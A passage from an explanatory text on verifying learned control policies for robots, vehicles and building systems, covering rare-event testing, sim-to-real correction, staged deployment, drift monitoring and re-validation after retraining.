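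A poor predictor makes the estimate unreliable, but does not bias it as long as every condition in which the policy can fail has some chance of selection. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, most tests will miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The method therefore depends on early policies failing in ways related to those of the finished one. Replaying the situations that caused failures in training was riskier. For one of the five humanoid policies, replay found no failures, although random testing showed that the policy could still fall.

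Guided testing also helps choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method found failures quickly and picked a policy more than three times as reliable.

Many accidents depend on a sequence of events rather than on the starting conditions. For such cases, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) constructs an adversarial decision process from the original task and the policy under test. In a warehouse simulator, the adversary could control when a pedestrian speeds up, stops or turns. Weighted failures need their own error limits, because the 3/n formula applies only to trials drawn from normal use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a limit for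 a finite number of samples.

In the humanoid and driving experiments, the method reduced only the number of simulated episodes, and its estimates apply to the simulators. Even 15,000 one-minute trials would take more than ten days on a real robot, and the method would deliberately make the robot fall far more often than usual.

### Using simulated and real trials together

Testers can use a few real trials to correct an estimate from a large simulation if they run the same situations in both. Suppose 100,000 simulated stops by the warehouse robot average 1.00 metre. The engineers then carry out 20 real stops and simulate each one with the same load and starting speed. The real stops are on average 12 centimetres longer than the matching simulated ones, so the corrected estimate is 1.12 metres.

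Pairing each real stop with a simulation of it makes this estimate precise. Real stopping distances might have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres because loads and speeds differ, while the gap between each real stop and its simulation might have a standard deviation of only 5 centimetres. Without the simulator, the engineers would need 36 times as many real stops for the same precision.

The benefit largely disappears for rare accidents that the simulator leaves out. If the robot has no accident in 20 real trips chosen at random, accidents missing from the simulator could still occur in up to 14% of trips, by the zero-failure formula. Running more simulated trips doesn't lower that figure. Engineers can do better by concentrating their real trials on situations where they have reason to distrust the simulator, such as wet floors or reflective packaging.

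### From the test bench to full operation

Testing before release cannot establish that a policy's failure rate is very low, so operators usually give the policy control in stages to limit the damage from early failures.

Testing begins in software. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator based on a digital twin of the cooling plant for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can use it to compare rule-based and learned controllers under the same weather and server loads.

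A hardware-in-the-loop test then connects some of the real equipment to the simulator. The warehouse robot's onboard computer, for example, could receive simulated scanner readings and send commands to real motors on a bench. This can reveal an overloaded processor, a dropped message or a delay before the brakes respond, but not hazards the simulator omits, such as a wet floor.

In shadow operation, the policy receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but the existing controller continues to run the machine. Engineers record both sets of commands and study where they differ. This exposes the policy to real noise and people without letting it hurt anyone. Engineers can also count early on how many of the policy's commands break a written rule, such as driving above walking pace near a person.

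Shadow operation cannot show what the policy's own actions would lead to. If the old controller slows down before a junction and the new policy would not, the next sensor reading still comes from a slow robot, so the new policy never has to handle arriving too fast. A month without a dangerous command shows only that the policy behaves well in situations the old controller creates.

The policy then gets limited authority. An operator might restrict the warehouse robot to one aisle, a top speed of half a metre per second and hours when few people are present, with an independent emergency stop. The team in the Chinese data centre began with only some of a room's cooling units. Robotaxi companies limit the areas and types of road where their cars can drive. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving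 in only five of its 13 operating areas.

The operator should decide in advance how much evidence each stage requires. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen no more than once per 1,000 hours, ten robots would each need to run for 300 hours without one. Restarting the count after every accident would make the test too easy to pass. Robots that average exactly one accident per 1,000 hours have a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without an accident on any one attempt, but a better than even chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts. Earlier accidents therefore have to count, unless engineers have found and removed their cause.

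A long record without incidents at one stage is also weaker evidence of safety at the next stage than it may seem. The robot needs 6 centimetres to stop at half a metre per second and 1 metre at 2 metres per second. A fault in detecting people could therefore be harmless at the lower speed but cause an injury at the higher one. Each increase in speed or area needs its own period of observation.

Operators should be able to withdraw a policy's authority as easily as they grant it. Sataua reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides after similar incidents in May 2026 and brought them back gradually from late July. When the problem recurred in November, the company stopped the rides again but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

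Testing continues in full operation, when the policy runs at its intended speed and across its intended area. A large fleet produces more operating hours in a week than most trials do in a year, and its operator can use the data to tighten the limits if someone records failures reliably.

### Watching for changed conditions

A policy can fail in a situation that its tests did not cover, or in a familiar situation that has changed. Counting accidents is a slow way to detect such a distribution shift. If worn tyres raise a robot's accident rate from one per 10,000 hours to one per 1,000, the operator will wait 1,000 hours on average for the next accident, and that one accident will not prove that the rate has changed.

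Measurements that change before an accident are more useful than those that change only afterwards. If a robot that should stop in 1 metre takes 1.25 metres, operators can detect the braking problem at the first hard stop. They can also track how often the safety filter overrides the policy, how often people take over, and how far sensor readings have drifted from those in the tests. The construction closures show the value of such signals, since California's regulator acted on them before any crash.

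The noise tests in *CORE-RL* suggest a practical threshold. If a policy passed with sensor errors of up to 5% but failed at 10%, the operator can measure errors in service and withdraw approval when they exceed 5%. This works only for conditions that the tests varied. For example, a new type of trolley that the scanner detects poorly may leave the measured noise unchanged.

A monitor should base each alarm on more than one reading. If it misjudged one decision in 1,000, a robot that makes 288,000 decisions in a shift would set off 288 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them. Requiring an unusual reading to persist for a second removes many of these alarms, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time, so a slow monitor can supplement an emergency stop but can't replace it. If the reading persists, the robot can slow down or return control to the older controller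 while engineers investigate.

### Evidence after an update

The zero-failure bound applies to one fixed policy on one fixed machine. Retraining produces a different policy, whose failure rate may be higher even if its average performance improves. The building controller in the Trane trials retrained every day. If each day's policy were judged only on its own record, 24 hours without a failure would give an upper bound of about 12% per hour on its failure rate.

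Training a model on difficult cases can also make it worse at ordinary ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two training sets of equal size in a small experiment on classifying points. The first set covered many kinds of ordinary example and one kind of difficult example, while the second covered one ordinary kind and many difficult kinds. Accuracy on difficult regions missing from the first set was 45.4% after training on that set and 77.2% after training on the second, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 92.4% to 70.8%. The paper's robot system therefore keeps the original policy unchanged and switches to a specialist policy in situations that a learned model rates as risky. The switch also needs testing, because it can choose the wrong policy.

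Waymo's record has the same weakness on a larger scale. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo answers that it evaluates every new release separately before using it, and that each release alone has too few miles for a statistical comparison. Reimer's objection still holds for the newest release, whose safety depends mostly on the tests before its launch. The pooled miles are better evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases than about any single release.

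Operators can keep relying on some of the earlier evidence about a policy's safety if they limit what each update changes. For example, if they add a rule for a warehouse robot's loading bay in separate software that runs only there, the robot's record in the aisles remains mostly valid. Retraining a single neural network on loading-bay data would make that record much less reliable, because the same weights also control the robot in the aisles. After each update, operators can rerun every past failure and a large random sample of ordinary situations in the simulator, then repeat a shorter version of the staged release.

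If a safety filter works with any policy, engineers can retrain the policy and still rely on earlier evidence that the unchanged filter prevents collisions, although they have to check that the robot still does its job. If they replace the robot's brakes instead, the filter may now use the wrong stopping distance, so they have to measure the brakes and test the filter again before the robot returns to full speed.
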